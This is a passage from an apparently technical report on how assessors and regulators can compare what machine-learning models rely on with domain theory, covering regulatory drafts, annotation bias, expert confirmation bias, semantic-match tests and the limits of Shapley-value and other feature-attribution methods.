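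The comparison is still optional under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*. The OECD asks for a discussion of mechanism "when possible", and each authority can decide how much weight to give it. An element missing from the documentation counts as highly uncertain unless there is a valid justification, but the prediction can still be acceptable for some purposes. Theory has the most influence near the edge of a model's domain. Assessors should normally disregard a prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the domain. If the substance is close to the boundary or its position is unclear, they use the reliability assessment, including mechanism, to decide whether to accept the prediction. Each assessment covers one regulatory purpose, and the OECD tells assessors to repeat it before using the model for another. The framework's second edition adds a format for reporting results that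 combine several predictions.

The OECD also points to a case in which something close to a comparison with theory is compulsory. Under ICH M7, an international guideline on impurities in medicines that might cause mutations, a company that relies on (Q)SARs needs predictions from two models, one statistical and one based on experts' rules. Each statistical prediction therefore comes with one based on chemical knowledge, but this requirement doesn't make anyone examine what the statistical model has learnt.

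The European Union's draft rules on AI in medicine manufacturing come closest to making that examination a duty. The European Commission and PIC/S, a scheme through which medicine inspectorates cooperate, consulted on them from July to October 2025. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the text was still a draft in early November 2026, and regulators expected a final version by the end of the year. The draft, *Annex 22*, applies to models in critical applications, where an error would directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A specialist in the manufacturing process must take responsibility for a detailed description of the intended use, including common and rare variations in the input data, and this description must be approved before acceptance testing starts. During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each decision, such as the rejection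 of a product. Those features should then be reviewed as part of approving the test results, to ensure that the model relies on "relevant and appropriate features".

The draft uses "should" throughout, but it does not qualify the review with "if possible". Only the choice of technique is flexible, as companies should use feature attribution or heat maps "where applicable". The review does not replace performance tests. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, whatever its features look like. The draft's weakness is that it does not specify who should judge the features, what knowledge they should use or what should happen if they find an unsuitable one. The reviewer who approved of "sterile" as a warning word would have met this requirement. The description of the intended use would have been a better safeguard, because it would have had to mention the packaging site.

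The draft annex covers only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input, and it rules out generative AI in critical applications. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency has been reassessing that exclusion and has scheduled a workshop on the annex for the summer of 2026.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from the intended use, which it calls the "context of use". Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (draft, 7 January 2025) covers models whose output supports a decision about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What to Provide* describes the draft's seven-step process for establishing that a model's output is credible for a specific context of use, taking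 the model's risk into account. The draft is not legally binding, so it cannot require a company to compare a model with pharmacological theory, but a company could include such a comparison in its case for credibility. Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the draft excludes drug discovery. Researchers are most likely to want a model's help in finding a mechanism at that stage.

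## Choosing the knowledge to compare with and writing down what it predicts

Europe's draft annex on medicine manufacturing tells companies to check that a model relies on appropriate features, but doesn't say what to check them against. An assessor has to choose this reference knowledge, which is the part of the domain theory to compare the model with. It may be an equation, a mechanism, a database or a specialist's opinion, and the choice largely determines which faults the assessor can find.

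### Laws, mechanisms and working rules

Conservation laws give the most precise predictions. In the SIR model, the three rates of change add up to zero, so *S*, *I* and *R* must always add up to the population *N*. If a network forecasts 6,000 susceptible, 1,500 infected and 2,700 removed people in a town of 10,000, the total is 10,200, so at least one figure is wrong. This check doesn't require knowing β or γ. But any forecast that adds up to 10,000 passes, even one in which everybody who recovers is immediately susceptible again, which contradicts the model. The law also holds only for a closed town. If 200 students had arrived that week, a correct forecast would add up to 10,200 and fail the check.

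The full equations predict more, but they also rely on more assumptions. Infections peak when β*S*/*N* equals γ, so with β at 0.5 per day and γ at 0.2 per day, the peak should come when 40 per cent of the town is still susceptible. This calculation assumes everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If people mostly mix within households and schools, a trained network that predicts the peak at a different percentage may be right even though it disagrees with the equations.

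A known mechanism usually predicts a direction but not an amount. Toxicologists would expect a chemical that binds more readily to proteins to be more likely to cause a skin allergy, but they can't work out how much more likely from the mechanism alone. They can therefore use it to rule out a network whose predicted risk falls as protein binding increases, but not to choose between networks whose predicted risk rises steeply or gently. Mechanisms are also often incomplete, so a network that had learned an undiscovered route to allergy would seem to rely on irrelevant features.

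The working rules of a profession are less secure than either. Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, followed an Australian hospital project to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in emergency patients. The project's data showed that rule-based thresholds were very limited predictors of sepsis, which led to a rethink of the criteria. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with four people on the project, so it doesn't establish how poor the thresholds were. Still, an assessor who had marked the model down for departing from the thresholds could have been penalising it for an improvement.

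### Databases and the genes biologists have studied

A curated database such as the Gene Ontology gives yes-or-no predictions about thousands of genes at once. Its main weakness is that a missing entry can mean either that the gene lacks the function or that nobody has checked.

Biologists have looked very unevenly. Researchers measure this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

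$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the number of annotations of gene $i$ and $n$ is the number of genes. It is 0 if all genes have equally many and approaches 1 if one gene has them all. Two genes with one and nine annotations give 0.4. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, found that the coefficient for human genes in the Gene Ontology rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, while the number of annotations grew from 32,259 to 185,276. Switching to another database doesn't solve the problem. The coefficient was 0.33 for Reactome, a database of biological pathways, 0.68 for known protein structures and 0.70 for drug targets.

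A count of annotations can overstate what is known about a protein, because some annotations carry little information. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used only annotations based on experiments and weighted each term by its rarity. Of the proteins with any such annotation for molecular function, 36 per cent had only "protein binding". That term carries 0.15 bits of information, as would any term that about 90 per cent of proteins have. The protein huntingtin had 1,052 annotations for molecular function, but the 900 from large-scale experiments contributed only 5 bits. By this measure, inequality between proteins in molecular function annotations stayed at around 0.6 from 2013 to 2022, though it fell from 0.59 to 0.51 among proteins that already had annotations by 2013.

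The imbalance would matter less if biologists had concentrated on the genes that matter most, but Haynes and colleagues found little sign of this in data on gene activity from more than 41,000 patients with 104 conditions. Among pairs of a gene and a disease with at least ten publications, the number of publications had no correlation (−0.003) with the strength of the evidence that the gene's activity changes in the disease. It had a weak correlation (0.11) with the number of ontology annotations the gene already had. They acknowledge that genes such as BRCA1 in breast cancer may matter in ways that gene activity doesn't show, but they found no significant correlation between the number of publications and evidence from genetic variants either. They suggest that the bias reinforces itself because researchers whose experiments yield hundreds of candidate genes follow up the ones whose annotations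 they can interpret, and those genes then gain more annotations.

Gaps in knowledge about genes are systematic. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, found that many genes implicated in cancer are poorly studied, and that these are more likely to be specific to primates. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less conserved and active in fewer tissues, which makes them harder to study by the usual methods. A model that favours conserved genes will therefore tend to pick well-annotated ones, and its choices may look biologically meaningful for that reason alone. A model that finds a new disease gene may also seem to have made a mistake, because curated lists of disease genes include few little-studied genes. In the lists examined in *Evaluation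 of input data modality choices on functional gene embeddings*, almost no gene had fewer than 15 publications.

An assessor can avoid treating missing knowledge as disagreement. Suppose a model relies on 50 genes, of which 30 have an informative annotation, and 24 of those fit the theory. The assessor should report 24 out of 30, with 20 unknown, rather than 24 out of 50. The assessor should also record which database release supplied the annotations, because curators add and remove them every year.

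### Expert judgement and confirmation bias

A specialist can recognise things that no database lists, such as a shadow on an X-ray that comes from the patient's clothing. But specialists often disagree. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), three dermatologists scored explanations of skin-disease models. Their agreement was 0.42 on whether the explanations were correct and 0.37 on whether they were informative, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

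Specialists are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what they already believe and neglect evidence against it. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, argue that feature attribution, which scores how much each input influenced a model's output, encourages this bias. For an image, the scores can be displayed as a heatmap. In their example, a clinician uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders from scans. The heatmap highlights fat in the liver, and the clinician, who knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition, concludes that the model has learnt to detect it. But the heatmap shows only where the influential pixels are. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, reproduce an example in which a heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" highlights a dog's face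 and paw. It looks convincing on its own, but the heatmap for "transverse flute" on the same picture is almost identical.

A prediction is less likely to succeed by chance if it is written down before anyone examines the model. Suppose an expert would accept any of ten features as sensible, and each has a 10 per cent chance of appearing among the model's most influential features by chance. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one sensible feature appears is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the expert has to name one feature beforehand, the probability that it appears is 10 per cent. Choosing the threshold, subgroup or attribution method afterwards also makes an accidental match more likely. A useful prediction therefore specifies the feature, the direction and size of its effect, the cases it covers and the result that would count against it.

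The study by Xu and colleagues offers indirect evidence for writing predictions down first. In it, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from AI. Some made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw the suggestion first. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. The participants were judging patients, not models, but someone assessing a model is probably open to the same influence.

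### Testing for semantic match

Cinà and colleagues say an explanation has a semantic match when what people see in it is what it really captures. They think this is straightforward for a table of patient data, where a score for blood pressure can only refer to blood pressure, but not for a pattern across many inputs, such as an organ in an image. For such patterns, they ask whether all cases with similar explanations fit the proposed meaning, and whether all cases that fit the meaning have similar explanations. In *Fixing confirmation bias*, they turn these questions into a procedure.

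The assessor starts with a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", where A specifies the cases and B describes the expected explanation. Suppose a network detects heart failure on chest X-rays. An enlarged heart is a common sign of heart failure, so the hypothesis might be that the network relies mainly on the heart area when the heart is enlarged. To make this testable, the assessor defines A as "a radiologist has marked the heart as enlarged, and the network predicts heart failure", and B as "at least half of the attribution lies within the heart's outline".

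Six X-rays satisfy A, and the heart's share of the attribution in them is 70, 64, 60, 52, 48 and 10 per cent. The first four also satisfy B, so the hypothesis has a validity of 67 per cent. Validity, a measure from earlier work by other researchers, counts the 48 and 10 per cent X-rays equally as failures. The assessor therefore also defines a distance between explanations, here the difference between the heart's shares, and chooses one X-ray that satisfies the hypothesis as a reference. The median distance from the reference shows how consistent the explanations are. With the 60 per cent X-ray as the reference, the others are 4, 8, 10, 12 and 50 points away, so the median is 10.

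Finally, the assessor calculates an AUC, the probability that a random X-ray that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference than a random one that doesn't. Here it is 1, because the three that satisfy the hypothesis are 4, 8 and 10 points away and the other two are 12 and 50. With the 52 per cent X-ray as the reference, the AUC drops to 0.5, because the 48 per cent X-ray is now the closest. Cinà and colleagues deal with this in their image and text experiments by using every case that satisfies the hypothesis as the reference in turn.

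They tried the procedure in four experiments, using the attribution method SHAP. In the first, they generated data in which one feature raised or lowered the outcome, depending on a second feature. A model learnt this perfectly. The hypothesis that its attributions reflected part of the pattern had an AUC of 0.99, but the median distance was 0.20, which they considered too large. They then noticed that their distance included a third feature that had nothing to do with the hypothesis. Without it, the median fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92, and they accepted the match. Their reason for the change is sound, but they made it after seeing the result. Leaving out a feature can never increase a distance of this type, so the median could not have got worse.

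In the second experiment, a network judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with the shapes around it, and was right 91.5 per cent of the time. Cinà and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the red shape received at least 10 per cent of the attribution when the network was right, and the contradictory hypothesis that it received less than 5 per cent. Both had a high AUC and a small median distance, and the paper describes both as good matches. This happens because the hypothesis and the distance are both based on the red shape's share of the attribution. If the reference is the case with the highest share, the AUC of an "at least" hypothesis has to be 1, whatever the network does. An assessor who uses this procedure should therefore always report the validity as well.

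The researchers reasonably concluded from the small distances that the red shape generally received little attribution. The largest and smallest shapes also determine the right answer, but even with the red shape included, the three together tended to receive less than half the attribution. The researchers say this proves that the network relied on spurious correlations. That seems too strong, since a network can't tell which shape is the largest without taking the others into account.

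In the third experiment, a network sorted photographs by whether they contained a vehicle, with 87.6 per cent accuracy. The results suggest that labelled objects typically received about half of the attribution, which Cinà and colleagues regard as the desired behaviour. How impressive this is depends on the objects' size, because an object that fills half the picture would get half of any evenly spread attribution.

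The fourth experiment gives the best evidence. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about passages whose first sentence always contained the answer, and another on passages with the answers spread evenly. The opening sentence consistently received more than half of the attribution in the first model, and usually between 10 and 20 per cent in the second. The procedure distinguished the two models, and the first model's poor results on ordinary passages confirmed that it had a fault. But a simple histogram of the attribution shares shows the same difference, so stating the right hypothesis may have mattered more than the two measures.

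All of this assumes that the attributions are faithful, as Cinà and colleagues point out. Their experiments involved only models, so they did not test whether the procedure reduces people's confirmation bias. *UNMASK* (2026) tests written hypotheses about text classifiers without using attributions. It takes examples that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label contradicts it, and checks whether the classifier predicts the label associated with the cue more often than it does when the cue is absent. This is much the same as comparing kinases with other proteins in the cancer case, and it requires only the model's predictions.

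### Whether specialists notice a faulty model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran the most direct trial of whether explanations alert clinicians to a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They were given descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

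One of these biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports that the heatmaps showed the model used irrelevant information such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant the explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice.

| Model shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
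|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0 per cent without AI. Heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 percentage points (calculated before rounding), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but clinicians didn't spot the fault reliably enough to ignore the model. They were also diagnosing patients, and someone whose only task is to find out what a model relies on might do better.

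*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network to alter photographs of skin just enough to change the classifier's output. This produced pairs of pictures of the same lesion, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. Their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes how two dermatologists compared the pictures. They worked separately and didn't know which picture was which or which classifier it came from. They said which picture looked more like melanoma and listed every difference they could see.

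The dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion in most pairs, and the classifiers nearly always treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. They also found that some classifiers responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin or a pink tint across the whole picture. The researchers tested the effect of the tint by changing the colour of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker shifted one classifier's predictions towards benign and another's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' notes implied. The researchers could not test most of the other features this way, because they had no reliable method of changing one without affecting the rest.

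The audit worked partly because the dermatologists described differences instead of judging whether an explanation made sense. Agreement with experts is still a limited test of a model. The app that agreed best with the dermatologists about which picture looked malignant was not the most accurate classifier, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that people may miss patterns that matter only to a machine.

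Physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues appear to have done better than those in the trial with biased models. When the AI's help included explanations written by a language model, they benefited whether or not the AI was right. But without AI they named the correct condition first in only 11.5 per cent of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. Lay people, who had the simpler task of telling melanomas from moles, were easier to mislead. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw only its prediction and by 21.1 points if they also saw a language model's explanation.

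### Language models as judges

Researchers have begun to use language models in place of experts, because a large network can have thousands of internal features to examine. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a test on chest X-rays of people with and without a collapsed lung. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers broke an image network's output into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of patients. A language model then scored how spurious each feature seemed, without labels showing which images contained drains.

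Withholding those labels makes this a fair test in one respect, because researchers can later compare the scores with them. But chest drains are a well-known shortcut that other researchers described in 2020, and the language model's training data may have included those descriptions. Success wouldn't show that the model can recognise a shortcut nobody has written about. A language model trained on the published literature may also be biased towards well-studied genes, as the literature is.

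Telling a language model what the classifier predicted may also bias how it describes the features. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to explain a classifier's diagnoses, including the wrong ones. When the classifier had mistaken an unusual mole for a melanoma, the language model described the mole's shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma. It rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A language model should therefore judge features without knowing the prediction, as the dermatologists did in the audit.

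### Blinding, independent raters and decoys

There is a clear reason for blinding, but little direct evidence that it helps in this setting. DeGrave and colleagues blinded their dermatologists and randomised the order of the pictures, but didn't run the audit without these precautions for comparison. The best support for blinding is still the finding that people did worse when they saw a wrong suggestion before forming their own view.

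The case for independent raters is stronger, because the three dermatologists agreed only modestly, which shows how much a verdict can depend on who gives it. Raters should score separately before they discuss their answers, and the assessor should report how far they agreed. But more raters won't correct an error they all learnt in training. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) recommends that model developers and domain experts examine suspicious features together, which may help when the cause is technical and doctors wouldn't recognise it.

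Decoys are explanations that the assessor knows to be false, mixed in with the real ones. The assessor uses them to measure how strongly an expert's approval indicates that an explanation is correct. Suppose an expert approves 80 per cent of correct explanations and 70 per cent of decoys. If an explanation starts with a 50 per cent chance of being correct, approval raises that chance to only 53 per cent. If the expert approves just 10 per cent of decoys, approval raises it to 89 per cent. The deliberately biased models in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues served a similar purpose. If the researchers had tested only the standard model, they would have seen accuracy rise with heatmaps and might have concluded that clinicians were using the heatmaps to check the model.

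## Putting what the model relies on into the terms of the field

A toxicologist might predict that a network's estimate of allergy risk will be higher for chemicals that bind more readily to proteins. Checking this requires a description of the network's behaviour in the same terms. Input-level methods provide one without examining the network's weights. The analyst changes the inputs, records how the predictions change, and summarises the effect of each input.

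### Partial dependence, feature importance and Shapley values

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. For a model $f$ and a value $v$ of feature $j$, it plots

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(v,X_{-j})\bigr],$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for the other features and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all cases. For the network that forecasts influenza admissions, an analyst would set new infections to 100 on every day in the records, leave the day of the week alone and average the forecasts. The analyst would then do the same for 200, 300 and so on. A flat curve means that the forecasts don't depend on infections on average. They could still rise with infections on weekdays and fall at weekends, so it helps to plot curves for single cases too.

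The conditional form averages only over cases that really have the value $v$:

$$\mathrm{cPD}_j(v)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_j=v\bigr].$$

This is what the model predicts, on average, for days that did have 100 infections, along with whatever else is typical of such days.

Feature importance measures how much worse the model predicts without the information in a feature. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

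$$\mathrm{FI}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j})\bigr)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(Y,f(X)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $L$ the loss and $\tilde X_j$ a replacement for the feature's true value. For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles the feature's values among all the cases. For conditional importance, the replacement comes from cases whose other features are similar. Analysts can also retrain the model without the feature and compare the errors. A high score means that accuracy suffers, but it gives no direction, so it can't confirm that risk *rises* with protein binding.

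Shapley values divide a single prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they share out a payoff among players who join a team one at a time. Here the payoff $v(S)$ is the prediction to expect from someone who knows only the features in the set $S$. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\bigl[v(S_R\cup\{j\})-v(S_R)\bigr],$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $R$ runs over every order in which they can join, and $S_R$ contains those that join before $j$. A value of +6 means that learning the feature raises the expected prediction by 6, averaged over all the orders. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. SHAP, the attribution method that Cinà and colleagues used in their experiments, estimates them.

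The marginal definition fills in the features that are not in $S$ with values from all cases, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$. The conditional definition uses only cases that match on the features in $S$, $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$.

### One model with two correct explanations

Suppose lamps are a greenhouse's only source of heat, so its light $x_1$ and temperature $x_2$ always rise and fall together. Both are scaled so that they are always equal and average 0. A model uses the formula $f=2x_2$ to forecast how many millimetres more than average the plants will grow in a week. In a week when both are 3, the forecast is 6 mm more than average.

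| Known features | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0 | 6 |
| Temperature | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Under the marginal definition, light contributes 0 and temperature contributes 6 regardless of the order in which they are added, so the Shapley values are 0 for light and 6 for temperature. Under the conditional definition, the feature added first contributes 6, because knowing either one reveals the other, and the feature added second contributes 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a value of 3. Both calculations are correct, but the model appears to ignore light under the marginal definition and to use light and temperature equally under the conditional one.

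The other methods divide in the same way. The ordinary partial dependence curve is flat for light and has a slope of 2 for temperature, while the conditional curves both have a slope of 2. If the forecasts are perfect and temperature has a variance of 1, shuffling temperature raises the mean squared error from 0 to 8, and shuffling light leaves it at 0. Conditional importance is 0 for both, since the light level fixes the temperature and the replacement value is always the true one. Retraining without temperature doesn't increase the error either, because the new model can use light instead.

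The grower can't learn from any of these results whether light or temperature makes plants grow. The formulas $2x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ would give the same forecast in every week on record, though their marginal Shapley values are (6, 0) and (3, 3). Their conditional values are both (3, 3). *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that models with the same output on all realistic data also have the same conditional values. To find the cause, the grower would have to change the light without changing the temperature, perhaps with cooler lamps. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation describes the model and not how the phenomenon is structured.

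Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and then set applicants' features to their average values, starting with the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal values, because conditional values gave credit to features that the model barely used. In a mortality model trained without body mass index, conditional values still gave credit to body mass index, which is correlated with waist size and other inputs.

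Conditional values did better in a biological test. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. But marginal values could recover more of the genes when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, so part of the problem was the choice of model.

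An assessor who wants to know whether a network relies on a feature needs the marginal definition. Its main drawback is that it can test the network on impossible cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which such inputs produce all of a feature's measured importance. Two features are always equal and unrelated to the outcome, and the model is $f=x_1-x_2$. It predicts 0 for every real case, with a mean squared error of 1. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to 3, so $x_1$ has an importance of 2. This accurately describes the model, but a scientist would be wrong to conclude that $x_1$ is related to the outcome.

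Conditional methods avoid impossible cases but are harder to calculate, because the analyst must also model how the features depend on one another. *xplainfi* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, offers several ways to do this and can report the uncertainty of the importance scores.

### Starting from a question about the world

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, blame much of the confusion on people mixing up two goals, auditing a model to find out how it behaves and whether it is any good, and using it to learn about the phenomenon. For the second goal, they propose "property descriptors", which summarize a model to answer a question about the world. These rely on the network as a whole, which approximates the best possible predictor under the loss function used in training. For the mean squared error, that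 predictor is the average outcome among cases with the same features, $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$.

Their example is a fictional researcher, Laura, who has real data on pupils in Portuguese schools and wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills. She can fit a straight line to the grades, which run from 0 to 20, and read the answer from its slope. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to that slope.

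Laura begins by making her question precise. She wants the average mathematics grade of pupils with each Portuguese grade, $Q(v)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_p=v]$. She then asks whether a perfect predictor could answer it. It could, provided she also knew how the other attributes vary among pupils with the same Portuguese grade, because

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_p=v]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[m(X)\mid X_p=v\bigr].$$

Suppose that a quarter of the pupils who scored 12 in Portuguese have failed a class before. If the perfect predictor gives 9 for these pupils and 13 for the others, the answer at 12 is ¼ × 9 + ¾ × 13 = 12. The right-hand side of the equation is the conditional partial dependence of the perfect predictor, so Laura can estimate the answer by calculating the same curve for her network. If she had asked whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve mathematics grades, she could not have answered the question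 this way, because it is about cause and even a perfect predictor trained on such records captures only associations.

To have enough pupils at each grade, Laura adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grades shifted up or down by one, two or three points. She considers this realistic because pupils' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. She then averages the network's predictions at each grade. The resulting curve rises clearly only between grades of about 8 and 17.

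Finally, she estimates the error. Some of it comes from the network not being the perfect predictor (model error), and some from averaging over a limited number of pupils (estimation error). She resamples the data and retrains the network to get confidence bands, which are narrow between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few pupils. Most of the uncertainty is model error.

The bands depend on the assumption that the learning algorithm, averaged over many possible training sets, would arrive at the perfect predictor. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. If the algorithm smooths out a real bend in the curve every time the network is retrained, the bands will be narrow around the wrong answer. The method also assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population and that the model fits well. It is hard to apply to images because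 scientists don't ask questions about single pixels.

Laura's case is a better illustration of how the procedure works than of why anyone should use it. She has a mathematics grade for every pupil, so she could average the grades directly and may not need the network. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend their method for cases where the features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or known only later, and advise against it where something more reliable is available.

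A post hoc assessment is closer to an audit, where a conditional curve can mislead. Suppose the perfume company's network had also taken a measure of protein binding as an input, but still relied only on the aldehyde group. In the company's data, strong binders would more often be aldehydes, so the conditional curve for binding would rise, as the toxicologists had predicted, but the ordinary partial dependence curve would be flat. The glue manufacturer needs to see the flat curve, because its ingredients mostly lack an aldehyde group.

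### When an attribution is no better than a guess

A positive Shapley value does not reliably show that increasing the feature would increase the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can fail completely for any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same score as its function would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, both have these properties.

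To see why, suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of stroke from blood pressure alone. Completeness requires the score for blood pressure to equal the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. If both are 30 per cent, the score is 0, even if a slightly higher pressure would raise this patient's predicted risk to 50 per cent. The average depends on predictions for other patients, whose blood pressure may be very different, and doesn't show how the prediction changes near this patient's blood pressure.

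Bilodeau and colleagues show that in a sufficiently flexible class of models, any score for a feature is compatible with any behaviour near a given case. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide which models respond to a feature. If their rule has at least an 80 per cent chance of correctly identifying each responsive model, it also has at least an 80 per cent chance of misclassifying some unresponsive model as responsive. Labelling models "responsive" at random 80 per cent of the time would do equally well.

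This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. The researchers therefore tested networks trained on five datasets of tables and three of images, using each method to infer whether raising a feature would raise the prediction and whether the prediction responded strongly to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near a case, such as the slope of its output, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

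They recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the result. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms. That many runs is feasible for most scientific models. A prediction such as "the estimated risk rises when protein binding increases by 10 per cent" is therefore easier to test than one about the size of a Shapley value.

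Later researchers have worked out when attributions are informative. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. It proves that SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general, and that slopes are informative if the function has small slopes and little curvature. An explanation can also become informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood and not just for one case, so an assessor should repeat an attribution on similar cases before interpreting it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, scoring single features can fail even for very simple functions, but scoring groups of features can succeed. In the greenhouse example, light and temperature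 scored as one group get 6 on either definition.

Scores can also change when someone retrains the same model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable rankings of correlated features in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They misdescribe the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both properties. Anyone can still check for instability by retraining. They recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 models, which can leave correlated features tied. If half the greenhouse models used light and half used temperature, the average marginal values would be (3, 3). *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends combining the models themselves before measuring importance, because the error in some importance scores depends mainly on how well the models fit.

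*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often gave different answers for the same model. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 per cent had met the problem in their work. Some disagreement is expected because some methods measure different things. Ewald and colleagues describe a model of daily bicycle rentals in which the ranking of temperature, season and humidity depends on whether one uses permutation importance or retrains the model without each feature. But if two methods that estimate the same quantity disagree, at least one estimate is wrong.

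*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. This produces a different model, and agreement between two methods doesn't make either faithful. A worse response is to choose whichever explanation looks right. Ewald and colleagues report that practitioners in an earlier study mostly chose methods by superficial criteria, such as how recent a method was or whether its results matched their intuition. The written prediction should therefore name the method as well as the feature.

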